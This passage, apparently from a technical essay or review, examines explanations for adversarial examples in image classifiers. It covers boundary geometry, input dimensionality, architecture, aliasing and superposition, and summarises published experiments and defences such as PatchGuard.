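Tanay and Griffin objected in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) that a picture's score grows with the number of pixels, as the attack's effect does. In the example above, going from 3,072 values to 150,528 raises the attack's effect from 0.60 to about 29.5. But if the larger picture is an enlargement of the smaller one, its score also grows 49-fold. A score of −0.3 becomes −14.7, so the attacker still has to move every value by half a level to bring the score to zero.

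They checked this with two linear classifiers that tell handwritten 3s from 7s. One used the original 28 by 28 pixel images and the other used the same images enlarged to 200 by 200, with a little noise added to both sets. Each classifier had an error rate of 2.7%. To get 99% of the digits misclassified, the attack had to move the small images a distance of 4.6 and the large ones 31. Spread evenly over the pixels, each distance is a change of about 0.16 per pixel, although the large images had 51 times as many pixels.

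Despite the objection, a large number of pixels can still explain why an attack does so much more damage than random noise of the same size, but not why the attack can be so small.

Tanay and Griffin also built a classification problem with 10,000-pixel images and no adversarial examples. In every image, the left half is random static, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. An attacker has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the classifier's decision boundary, and at that point a person would be unsure of the class too. So a linear classifier in a high-dimensional space isn't necessarily vulnerable.

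### A boundary that tilts towards the data

Their explanation works in just two dimensions. Suppose each picture has two pixels. The first is −1 in one class and +1 in the other, and the second is always 0. A boundary that depends only on the first pixel lies at a distance of 1 from every picture. If the boundary tilts by an angle θ, it still separates the classes perfectly, but the distance shrinks to cos θ, which is 0.17 at 80 degrees and 0.017 at 89 degrees. An attacker can then cross it by changing mainly the second pixel, which never varies in real pictures. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) also uses a two-dimensional example to argue that what matters is how close the boundary lies to the data, whatever the number of dimensions.

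Real pictures vary at least slightly in most directions, but tilting the classifier's boundary can still change very few of its answers. In one of Tanay and Griffin's calculations, the variance of the data is a million times smaller in one direction than in another. Tilting the boundary along the low-variance direction from 9 to 81 degrees changes the answer for only 0.2% of pictures, yet it brings the boundary about six times closer to the data.

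In their experiments with linear classifiers, overfitting tilted the boundary. When they only weakly penalised large weights, the classifier used directions in which the pictures varied little to fit individual training pictures, and small attacks succeeded. A stronger penalty removed the worst of the problem. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, gives a related condition for linear classifiers. Adversarial examples exist if the classifier's boundary is at a large angle to the true one, even when the picture is far from the classifier's boundary.

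Boundary tilting is the best geometric argument for the moderate version of the clean-training account, because clean pictures barely vary in many directions and noise adds variation in all of them. In the two-pixel example, a boundary tilted by 80 degrees would misclassify about 4% of copies with noise of σ = 0.1, so training on those copies would reduce the tilt. But at 70 degrees the error rate is already down to 0.03%, which leaves few errors for training to correct. The boundary would then be 0.34 from the pictures, twice as far as at 80 degrees but only a third of the maximum possible distance. That fits the modest gains from noise training in real networks. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes such tilts altogether.

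### The shape of real boundaries

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured part of this geometry in real networks. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, they searched for the shortest successful attack, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on. Against an ordinary network, they found about 50 such directions before the changes became noticeable. Along random mixtures of these directions, the boundary was usually only a little further away.

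The errors therefore fill broad regions. The work that first described these attacks hypothesized that adversarial examples are like the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every number but take up no room on the number line. The measurements contradict this hypothesis and support Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that the direction of an attack matters more than its exact end point. Broad regions also help explain physical attacks, since a printed pattern never reaches the network exactly as the attacker designed it.

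The measurements fit less well with the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training moved boundaries further from the pictures and also made them flatter, so a flat boundary is evidently not a weakness if it is far enough away. Salvatore and colleagues note that the linear theory does not easily explain why attacks with many small steps work better than a single step. If a network were truly linear, one step would be the best possible attack.

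### The argument that attacks are inevitable

A more ambitious theory holds that no classifier could avoid adversarial examples. It treats each picture as a point in a cube with one dimension for every colour value, each running from 0 to 1. If a region fills half the cube, nearly every point in the cube is close to it, an effect called concentration of measure. However many dimensions there are, at most a fraction e^(−πε²) of the cube lies further than ε from the region. For ε = 1.5, that is less than 0.1%. By comparison, two random points in the cube of 32 by 32 colour pictures are typically about 22.6 apart.

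When a classifier divides the cube among several classes, at most one class can fill more than half of it. For any other class, at least half of the cube lies outside the class's region, so almost every point in that region is close to a point with a different label.

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial dataset whose points lie on high-dimensional spheres. They proved that, for any model, the error rate limits how far points can be, on average, from the nearest error. The networks they trained came close to that limit. Shafahi and colleagues then extended the argument to classifiers that make no errors on ordinary pictures.

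Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, state this result after correcting a misprint in the published theorem. For a picture drawn from a given class, the probability *P* that it is already misclassified or has an adversarial example nearby satisfies

*P* ≥ 1 − *U* · e^(−π*n*γ) / (2π√(*n*γ)).

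Here *n* is the number of colour values. The size of the attack, γ, is the mean squared error, or the average squared change to those values. *U* is the highest density of the class anywhere in the cube, which is 1 if the class is spread evenly over the whole cube.

A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels has *n* = 12,288. If γ is 0.0001, a typical value changes by 1% of its range, which is hard to see. With *U* = 1, the formula gives a probability of at least 0.997. For larger pictures, this lower bound is even closer to 1.

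### How tightly real pictures cluster

But a class with *U* = 1 would consist almost entirely of static. Real photographs of one kind of object occupy a tiny part of the cube, so their density there is enormous. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the size of that part by fitting a box around all the pictures in a class, with its sides along the directions in which the pictures vary. They calculated λ = −ln(volume)/*n*, so a larger λ means the class occupies a smaller part of the cube.

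One of their datasets, VegSeed, contains 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed. At 64 by 64 pixels, the average λ for its classes was 1.82. A box with that λ would have 12,288 sides with a geometric mean length of 0.16. Since the class has to fit inside the box, *U* must be at least e^(λn), or about 10^9,712.

With this value of *U*, the formula guarantees only that the probability is above roughly −10^9,710, which is true of any probability. The bound is informative only if γ is about 0.58 or more. An attack of that size would change a picture more than replacing one picture of random static with another, since two such pictures differ by only 0.17 on average.

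The estimate of λ is rough, and the true volume could be quite different. Fitting the box takes more pictures than there are colour values, so the team made at least 30,000 per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and compressing the originals. VegSeed has only 300 originals per class. But λ would have to be around 0.0003 or less for the bound to be informative at γ = 0.0001, so even a very large error in the estimate would not make it informative.

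An empty bound does not show that robust classifiers exist. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues cite a proof by Pal and colleagues that tight clustering is necessary but not sufficient for a robust classifier. The classes must also be far enough apart, which is practically impossible to check for real photographs, so the theory does not settle whether a robust classifier exists for them.

### What happens when pictures get larger

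The team therefore ran experiments on VegSeed, Food-30 (a set of food photographs) and ResynthDB (a set of AI-generated pictures in which the task is to name the generator). They shrank every picture to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels across, which changed the number of values but kept the content the same. For each dataset and size, they trained four kinds of network in four ways: ordinary training, training on JPEG-compressed pictures, training on pictures cleaned by a denoiser, and adversarial training. This produced 192 models.

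They attacked each model digitally and recorded the mean squared error needed to fool it on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. For the most robust model at each size, the required error fell as the pictures grew, by a factor of about 6 on Food-30 and more than 20 on ResynthDB between the smallest and largest sizes. So fooling the model took a smaller average change per pixel in larger pictures.

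However, whether the attacks became smaller depends on how their size is measured. Most of the theory uses the total distance, √(*n*γ), and *n* grows 39-fold between images of 64 and 400 pixels per side. The table below converts some of the results to total distance.

| Network and dataset | Mean squared error, in millionths (64 → 400 pixels) | Total distance (64 → 400 pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, VegSeed | 1.74 → 0.17 | 0.15 → 0.29 |
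| ResNet-50, Food-30 | 13.5 → 1.7 | 0.41 → 0.91 |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training, Food-30 | 316 → 57 | 1.97 → 5.22 |
| ResNet-50, ResynthDB | 6.9 → 0.05 | 0.29 → 0.16 |

For the undefended version of CLIP, a vision-language model, the mean squared error fell tenfold on VegSeed while the total distance roughly doubled. The distance rose for every model on VegSeed and Food-30, and fell only for some of the models trained on ResynthDB.

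Mean squared error is probably the better guide to what a person would notice, because enlarging a picture and its attack together increases the distance but barely changes how they look. If larger pictures were only enlargements, as in Tanay and Griffin's test with digits, the mean squared error would stay constant and the distance would grow about sixfold. But in the theorem, the distance an attack needs does not depend on *n* if *U* stays fixed, so the mean squared error should fall 39-fold. Most of the results lie between these two cases, so larger pictures do make attacks fainter, but usually by less than the geometric theory suggests.

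Something besides the number of dimensions may also have changed, because a larger photograph contains fine detail that the smaller copy has lost, and a network can learn fragile patterns from that detail. The effect was strongest on ResynthDB, where Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suspect that the task relies on weak cues. The results for CLIP are also harder to interpret, because software resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before the network receives it. The network's input therefore had the same number of values throughout, while the number of values the attacker could set grew.

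The way a network was trained mattered at least as much as the size of its pictures. With 400-pixel pictures from Food-30, fooling the adversarially trained ResNet-50 took 33 times the mean squared error needed to fool the ordinary one. At 64 pixels, adversarial training multiplied the error needed by 23, while training on compressed or denoised pictures, with the same processing at test time, multiplied it by only about 1.4. The networks compared at each size had the same number of inputs, so the number of dimensions cannot explain these differences.

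An attacker who wants a particular wrong label, as with the turtle and the rifle, needs a somewhat larger change than one who accepts any wrong label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that, on the most robust models, choosing the label took on average two to four times the mean squared error, or about one and a half to two times the distance. They also proved that the extra change needed should vanish as *n* grows, but the proof requires *U* to stay bounded, so it has the same weakness as the original theorem.

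The team left open whether geometry, the data or the design of neural networks is responsible for the trend.

### The region a network calls "cat"

Salvatore and colleagues moved the argument from the dimensions of the picture to the dimensions of what the network has learned. For each class, they studied every possible input that a network assigns to it with at least 90% confidence. They sampled this region as follows:

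1. Start with static, choosing every colour value at random.
2. Change the values slightly in the direction that raises the network's confidence in "cat".
3. Pull any value that has left the permitted range back inside it.
4. Repeat until the confidence exceeds 90%.

They then estimated how many dimensions the samples fill, using the participation ratio. This is the sum of the variances along the samples' main directions, squared and then divided by the sum of the squared variances. If the samples varied equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio would be 10.

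For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For real photographs of one class, it was about 10, or about 20 by a second method based on distances between neighbouring samples. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had a ratio of more than 130,000 out of 150,528. Salvatore and colleagues argue that this is why a picture of a dog is always close to images that the network labels "cat".

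In a simplified model where the region is an ellipsoid, its squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 when the region has few dimensions to about 50 when it has all 3,072. The distance falls as predicted, but a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the longest change possible under the common limit of 8/255. So the number of dimensions does not by itself bring the region close enough to explain real attacks.

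They also compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robust accuracy. In the more robust networks, the regions had fewer dimensions and were further from random static. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250. In a few of their lowest-dimensional classes, some samples began to look like a horse, dog or deer, whereas samples from the ordinary network looked like static.

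This correlation does not establish whether either change caused the other. Adversarial training could have both made the networks robust and shrunk their regions. Separating the two effects would require training a network specifically to reduce the number of dimensions and then attacking it, which Salvatore and colleagues did not do. They describe fewer dimensions as a likely requirement for robustness.

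The sampling method may also produce part of the correlation. Every search starts from static, which varies in all 3,072 dimensions. If a network is easy to fool, the search stops after a short distance, and the sample is still mostly static. A million pictures of pure static would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, slightly below 3,072 because the sample is finite. For the same number of pictures at ImageNet size, the ratio would be about 131,000. The ordinary networks' figures are almost exactly the same. This would also explain why CLIP's region for a string of meaningless letters had as many dimensions as its region for "a photo of a bedroom".

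The result still shows that a small change can make the network confidently label almost any static a "cat", and the team found similar distances when they started from photographs. The network never trained on static, and a defender of the clean-training account could blame the result on that. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried training on static. One of their ordinary digit networks confidently classified 98% of random static images as digits. They managed to train a network that rejected all such images, but adding a single gradient step to the static fooled it again.

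### Does the geometry extend to stickers and sensors?

These theories and experiments concern small digital changes that can affect every pixel. The linear argument extends most easily to a patch. A patch that covers 5% of a picture and changes each value there by half its range can move a linear score by 0.025*mn*, compared with 0.031*mn* for a faint attack that moves every value by 8/255. Concentrating the change in one place therefore weakens the attack only a little, as long as the weights there are typical.

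However, an attacker with a patch controls fewer values. In a 32 by 32 picture, 5% is about 154 colour values, so by the same arithmetic an optimised patch would be about 12 times as strong as a random one, rather than 55 times. A plain black or white sticker gives the attacker even less choice, because all the pixels under it change together. If the weights beneath it had random signs, their effects would mostly cancel and the sticker would do little. Yet Eykholt and colleagues' stickers fooled the sign network in every stationary picture. The network must have responded to broad patterns on the sign, and the number of pixels does not explain why it learned to do so.

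The theorem by Shafahi and colleagues explains patches even less well. Even if real classes satisfied its assumptions, it would guarantee only that some damaging change of a certain size exists, and this change could involve every pixel, including the sky behind the sign. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes a geometric explanation that fits patches more closely because it measures an attack by how many pixels it changes, regardless of how much each one changes. But that measure lets the attacker choose pixels anywhere in the picture and set each one exactly, which is impossible with a printed sticker seen from 40 feet away.

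Among the sensor attacks, projected light fits the theory best. The optimised patterns that Man and colleagues projected into a camera worked far more often than plain pictures of signs, so adjusting many pixels helped, even through a lens. The flickering light that hides objects from a rolling-shutter camera has only a few settings to adjust. Sun and colleagues' lidar attack needed only about 60 false points, and the attacker could not use the detector's gradients, so the attack did not work by adding up thousands of tiny changes.

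## Is the model's architecture the cause?

A network's architecture is the calculations it performs, their order, and the parts of the picture that feed into each one. The claim that architecture causes adversarial examples can mean that a particular design creates the vulnerability, so networks built differently would be safe. It can also mean, more weakly, that every design is vulnerable but some are more vulnerable than others.

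The stronger claim does not fit the results of direct attacks on different designs. Most image networks are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters over the picture. Vision transformers, a newer family, cut the picture into squares and combine information from all of them. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) reports that transformers were just as vulnerable as convolutional networks to six attacks that had full access to the network. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also fooled all four kinds of network in their study of picture size.

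Some attacks also transfer between designs. The poster that Eykholt and colleagues optimised against YOLO v2 worked about as well indoors on Faster R-CNN, which finds objects in a different way. An attack that exploited only a peculiarity of one design should not transfer like this. But both detectors are convolutional, and in the 2021 tests attacks transferred unexpectedly little between transformers and other networks. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of how transformers fail, notes that engineers can defend against attacks by combining the two families, because a single perturbation is unlikely to fool both. So different designs share the vulnerability, but the perturbations that exploit it depend partly on the design.

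### How a small patch affects the whole decision

In a convolutional network, each unit in the first layer depends on a few neighbouring pixels. Each unit in the next layer depends on several of those units, so it covers a slightly larger area of the picture. The area that can influence a unit is its receptive field. Two layers of filters three pixels wide give a field five pixels wide. By the last layer of ResNet-50, the field is 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of a 224-pixel picture. Every unit in that layer can therefore respond to a patch anywhere in the picture, although each depends mostly on the pixels near the centre of its field.

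ResNet-50 reaches its answer by averaging the evidence from a grid of local features. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) measured how an attack affects this process by working out which answer each local feature would give by itself. On ImageNette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, 15.3% of these local answers were wrong without an attack. A patch covering 3% of the picture raised this to 56.4% and made the final answer wrong for 99.1% of pictures. The patch also produced a few extremely large values, which dominated the average.

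PatchGuard, the team's defence, addresses both problems. It uses a version of ResNet-50 with many of its three-pixel filters reduced to one pixel, which shrinks the receptive field to 17 pixels. The network then has a grid of 26 by 26 local features whose fields are 8 pixels apart. A patch covering 2% of the picture is about 32 pixels wide, so it can touch at most 6 by 6 of them, or about 5%. To reach its answer, the defence does the following:

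1. For each class, set any negative evidence to zero and add up the evidence in every 6-by-6 window of the grid.
2. Delete the window with the most evidence for that class.
3. Add up what is left, and choose the class with the highest total.

Suppose that a picture of a stop sign contains 30 units of evidence for "speed limit" outside the patch. The defence deletes the window with the most evidence for "speed limit", which leaves no more than 30 units however many the attacker adds. If the patch adds 1,000 units, the deleted window must contain at least 1,000. If the patch adds only 5, it may escape deletion, but then the deleted window must have contained at least 5 units from elsewhere. The attacker can also erase the evidence for "stop" under the patch, and the defence will delete a further window of it. If more than 30 units for "stop" survive both losses wherever the patch is, no patch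 of that size can change the answer to "speed limit". If the same calculation rules out every other class, the picture is guaranteed to be classified as "stop" despite any patch of that size.

| Patch size | ImageNette: no attack → guaranteed | ImageNet: no attack → guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.2% → 89.0% | 55.1% → 32.3% |
| 2% | 95.0% → 86.7% | 54.6% → 26.0% |
| 3% | 94.8% → 83.0% | 54.1% → 19.7% |

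An ordinary ResNet-50 was right on fewer than 1% of ImageNette pictures with an adversarial patch covering 3% of the image, while PatchGuard was guaranteed to be right on 83%. PatchGuard's training pictures had no added blur, glare or sensor noise, so this result is hard to reconcile with the strong version of the clean-training account. PatchGuard was less accurate than an undefended ResNet-50 on ordinary pictures, especially on ImageNet, where the ResNet-50 scored 76.1%.

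The design does not explain all of the protection, because the team also trained the network to improve its guarantee. But it does explain a good part. An older defence with ordinary training combined small receptive fields with a limit on how large each local value could become. On ImageNette, it guaranteed 74.6% accuracy against a 1% patch and 45.9% against a 3% patch. Small fields still need a safe way of combining the local answers, and the guarantee fell to zero when Xiang and colleagues turned off the deletion step. Shrinking the fields from 17 pixels to 9 slightly lowered the guaranteed accuracy, because the network then recognised fewer objects even without a patch.

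### Fine patterns that become coarse

Networks usually shrink their internal representation of an image as they process it, often by keeping only every second value in each row and column. Ribeiro and Schön (2021) explain in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing* that fine patterns can become indistinguishable from coarse ones after such a step. This is called aliasing, and engineers normally prevent it by blurring a signal before they shrink it.

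An attack might change a row of four values from 100 each to 108, 92, 108 and 92, as in the chequerboard that disappears when a camera moves away. If the next step keeps only the first and third values, it passes on 108 and 108, so a pattern that left the average unchanged becomes an evenly brighter area. Averaging each value with its neighbour first would have given 100 and 100. In a real network the values are usually filter outputs instead of pixels, but the arithmetic is the same.

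Ribeiro and Schön found aliasing in the middle layers of a trained classifier, although the classifier could in principle have learned the blur that prevents it. Photographs contain little very fine detail, so learning that blur probably does little to reduce a network's error in ordinary training.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022), in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, built the blur into the network. They also modified two other operations that can cause aliasing: max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small area, and the ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. None of these modifications involves learning. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step attack with full access to the network.

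| Network | No attack | Limit 2/255 | Limit 4/255 | Limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 11.7% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Blur on the input only | 90.8% | 29.7% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Anti-aliasing throughout | 87.4% | 61.7% | 25.7% | 5.7% |
| Adversarial training | 83.6% | 74.7% | 63.9% | 42.1% |

Anti-aliasing made the network much harder to fool with very faint changes but helped little at the common limit of 8/255. Blurring only the input helped far less, so most of the benefit came from changes inside the network.

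Aliasing may not account for the whole improvement. In ResNet-50, the blurring steps helped much less alone than with the modified ReLU, which leaves at least 60% of the values in each channel unchanged apart from a uniform shift. The modified ReLU could help for reasons other than reducing aliasing. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba argue that their changes cannot be hiding the gradients from the attack, because every step is differentiable. But a differentiable network can still have gradients too small to guide an attack, and a stronger attack might lower these figures.

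Grabinski and Keuper (2023), in *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, ran a narrower test that changed only the shrinking step. They started with an existing method that removes aliasing in theory but leaves other artefacts, and they removed those too. Without adversarial training, the networks did better on common corruptions and adversarial attacks, and their accuracy on clean pictures stayed about the same or improved. *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (2022), which introduced the earlier method, links aliasing to a known failure of fast adversarial training, in which networks trained on one-step attacks can suddenly lose their resistance to stronger ones. Aliasing increases at the same time, but either could be causing the other.

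Aliasing probably matters less for stickers than for digital attacks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba usually got most of the benefit of their anti-aliasing changes by applying them to only the first two or three of five blocks of layers, where the network still holds fine detail. Printing, distance and camera blur destroy that kind of detail.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

A typical vision transformer cuts the picture into squares 16 pixels wide. In every layer, self-attention lets each square use information from all the others, so the receptive field covers the whole picture from the first layer. If wide receptive fields alone made networks vulnerable to patches, transformers should be especially vulnerable to them.

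Early studies such as *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) reported that transformers resisted attacks better than convolutional networks in various settings. But Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, pointed out that such studies had compared networks of different sizes, typically ResNet-50, with about 25 million weights, and a transformer with about 86 million. The networks had also been trained on different data, for different lengths of time and with different alterations to the images.

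Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million weights. They trained both on ImageNet for the same time, and both were almost equally accurate on ordinary pictures. Under attacks with a limit of 0.001, the transformer classified 22.1% of pictures correctly and ResNet-50 classified 17.8% correctly. With a limit of 4/255, both scored zero.

After adversarial training, the transformer reached 35.5% accuracy against the strongest attack and ResNet-50 reached 26.4%. But ResNet-50 also reached 35.5% when its ReLU activation function, whose graph has a sharp corner at zero, was replaced with the smooth one that transformers use. So the activation function, a design detail that can be changed in either kind of network, explained the whole difference.

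Against patches, the transformer's advantage over ResNet-50 came from its training pictures. Bai and colleagues used an attack that placed four textured patches over at most 10% of each picture. Without adversarial training, the transformer classified 47.7% of the attacked pictures correctly and ResNet-50 classified 19.7% correctly. The transformer had trained with CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and mixes their labels. Adding CutMix to ResNet-50's training raised its accuracy to 49.1%, and adding RandAugment as well raised it to 52.4%.

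This seems to support the clean-training account, since nobody optimised the pasted rectangles against the network. But random patches gave Rao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network almost no protection. The attacks may explain the difference, because Bai and colleagues' attack drew its textures from a fixed collection, whereas Rao and colleagues optimised every colour in the patch.

The comparison also tests whether architectures that make fewer errors on corrupted images also make fewer under attack. Bai and colleagues' transformer did 9.9 points better than ResNet-50 on common corruptions, which they attributed mainly to self-attention, but it had no general advantage under attack. *RobustART* (2021), a benchmark that also matched the training, found instead that transformers resisted attacks better but handled natural noise worse. Neither study found that the architecture that handled corruption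 better also handled attacks better.

Later work has found that training matters more than the choice of architecture family. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) adversarially trained ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, and ViT-S, a transformer of similar size. They improved the training by starting from networks that could already classify ordinary pictures, altering the pictures more heavily, and training for longer. They also replaced each network's first layer, which cuts the picture into separate squares in one step, with a "convolutional stem" that shrinks the picture gradually. The table gives accuracy under attack at 4/255.

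| Version | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Basic adversarial training | 37.1% | 31.8% |
| Improved training | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| Improved training and convolutional stem | 49.5% | 48.1% |

The stem helped even more against kinds of attack that neither network had trained on. For attacks limited by total distance, it raised ConvNeXt-T's accuracy from 38.0% to 48.4% and ViT-S's from 37.5% to 50.4%. Gradual shrinking might reduce aliasing, which would explain the improvement, but Singh and colleagues did not test this.

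The largest recent comparison favours convolutional networks. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) took 40 pretrained networks and trained them further on attacks, using six small datasets and 1,440 combinations of network, method and dataset. With the longest training, a convolutional network did best on every dataset. But the researchers allocated tuning by computing time, which may have disadvantaged slower networks, and they did not test patches or networks with more than about 90 million weights.

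In that study, accuracy on clean, corrupted and attacked pictures tended to rise together, with an average rank correlation of about 0.8. This fits the clean-training account better than the two 2021 comparisons do. But every network had trained on attacks, and the networks that scored higher may have been better at recognising the objects.

Researchers still cannot explain why architecture families differ when they do. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) describes existing comparisons as largely empirical and lacking any analysis of how attention affects adversarial training.

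### Three features in two dimensions

Gorton and Lewis propose a cause that could affect both families. A layer has as many dimensions as it has units, but a network may need to represent many more features than that. It can do so by letting features overlap, which is called superposition.

Suppose a layer has two units. It can store "stop sign" as the direction (1, 0) and "speed limit" as (0, 1), which do not overlap. A third feature, such as "cloud", must overlap with at least one of them, so suppose the network stores it as (−0.6, 0.8). To measure how strongly a feature is present, the network multiplies the layer's two values by the feature's two numbers and adds the results.

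A picture with a strength of 1 for "stop sign", 0.2 for "speed limit" and no cloud produces (1, 0.2) in the layer, and the network outputs "stop sign". If an attacker adds a cloud of strength 0.6, the layer changes by (−0.36, 0.48) to (0.64, 0.68). The network then outputs "speed limit", although the evidence for the two signs hasn't changed.

The attacker can reach the boundary with a smaller change by altering all three features a little. Lowering "stop sign" to 0.80, raising "speed limit" to 0.40 and adding a cloud of strength 0.28 is a change of total length 0.40. If the layer had three units and no overlap, the shortest change that reached the boundary would have a length of 0.57, and it would make the picture genuinely ambiguous by bringing both signs to a strength of 0.6.

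Overlap does little harm on ordinary pictures, because most features are absent from any one picture. The general formula in Stevinson and colleagues makes this clear. If feature *i* has strength *aᵢ* and direction *vᵢ*, the reading for feature *j* is

*aⱼ* + Σ *aᵢ* (*vⱼ* · *vᵢ*), summed over every other feature *i*.

This sum, the interference, stays small when few features are active, but an attacker can slightly activate many features, each in the direction that helps the attack.

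Gorton and Lewis tested this in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Such networks store more features when each one appears less often, so the researchers trained 30 networks and varied how often the features appeared. Networks with more features per unit were generally more vulnerable, although vulnerability dipped where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. In the reverse experiment, adversarial training reduced the number of features per unit. In one comparison, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the adversarially trained one.

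No method exists for adjusting superposition in a full-sized network, so for ResNet18 the researchers could test only whether robustness affects superposition. They used versions of the network that others had adversarially trained at different strengths. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activity from a few features at a time, on each version. The autoencoders rebuilt the activity of the more robust networks more accurately, which suggests that those networks have less superposition. A many-step attack also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack barely changed it.

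The autoencoder result has another possible explanation. Adversarial training discourages fragile features, and a network with fewer features would be easier for an autoencoder to reconstruct even if overlap had not caused the vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that their results allow for other causes and that they cannot measure how much superposition contributes in real networks.

Stevinson and colleagues studied what determines which features overlap. In one experiment, small networks stored seven classes in two dimensions. When the evidence for each class appeared independently, networks with different random starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When classes tended to appear together in pairs, 33% transferred. When all seven followed a shared pattern, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred. Correlations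 in the data had shaped the arrangements, and networks with the same arrangement had the same weaknesses. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

The evidence from photographs is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues gave vision transformers a narrow layer just before the output and tested whether overlaps between classes in that layer predicted how an attack would affect the classes it was not aimed at. With two units for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the correlation was 0.89, but accuracy on ordinary pictures was only 58.7%. With ten units, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. So when the layer has enough units, overlap there explains little about an attack. Overlap in earlier layers could still matter, but it is much harder to measure. The team concludes that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability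 but not necessary.

### How design and training data interact

On this account, the size of a layer limits how many features it can store without overlap, and the training data influence which features overlap. The transformers that Stevinson and colleagues trained from different starting weights developed similar overlaps, such as "cat" lying close to "dog". Rain and sensor noise affect pictures of cats and trucks alike, so adding them to the training set would not obviously change these overlaps. Noise might help indirectly if it made fragile features useless and so left the network with fewer features to store. It might also lead a network to learn the blur that prevents aliasing. These experiments did not test either idea directly.

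A network's design can also affect how much it gains from a particular kind of training. For example, replacing the ReLU made adversarial training work better for ResNet-50. PBCAT's patch training protected Faster R-CNN from a repeating clothing texture much better than it protected DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector.

Few studies have tested these architectural explanations with physical attacks. The experiments on receptive fields, aliasing and superposition all used digital attacks, as did the matched comparisons of convolutional networks and transformers. PatchGuard's guarantee covers any pattern, including a printed one, but it assumes a single patch of limited size, whereas Eykholt and colleagues put several separate stickers on their stop sign. A direct test would train a convolutional network, a transformer and a network with small receptive fields on the same road-sign pictures,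 optimise stickers against each, and film the printed signs from a moving car. Repeating the test with rain, blur and sensor noise added to the training pictures would show whether the benefit of such pictures depends on the architecture.
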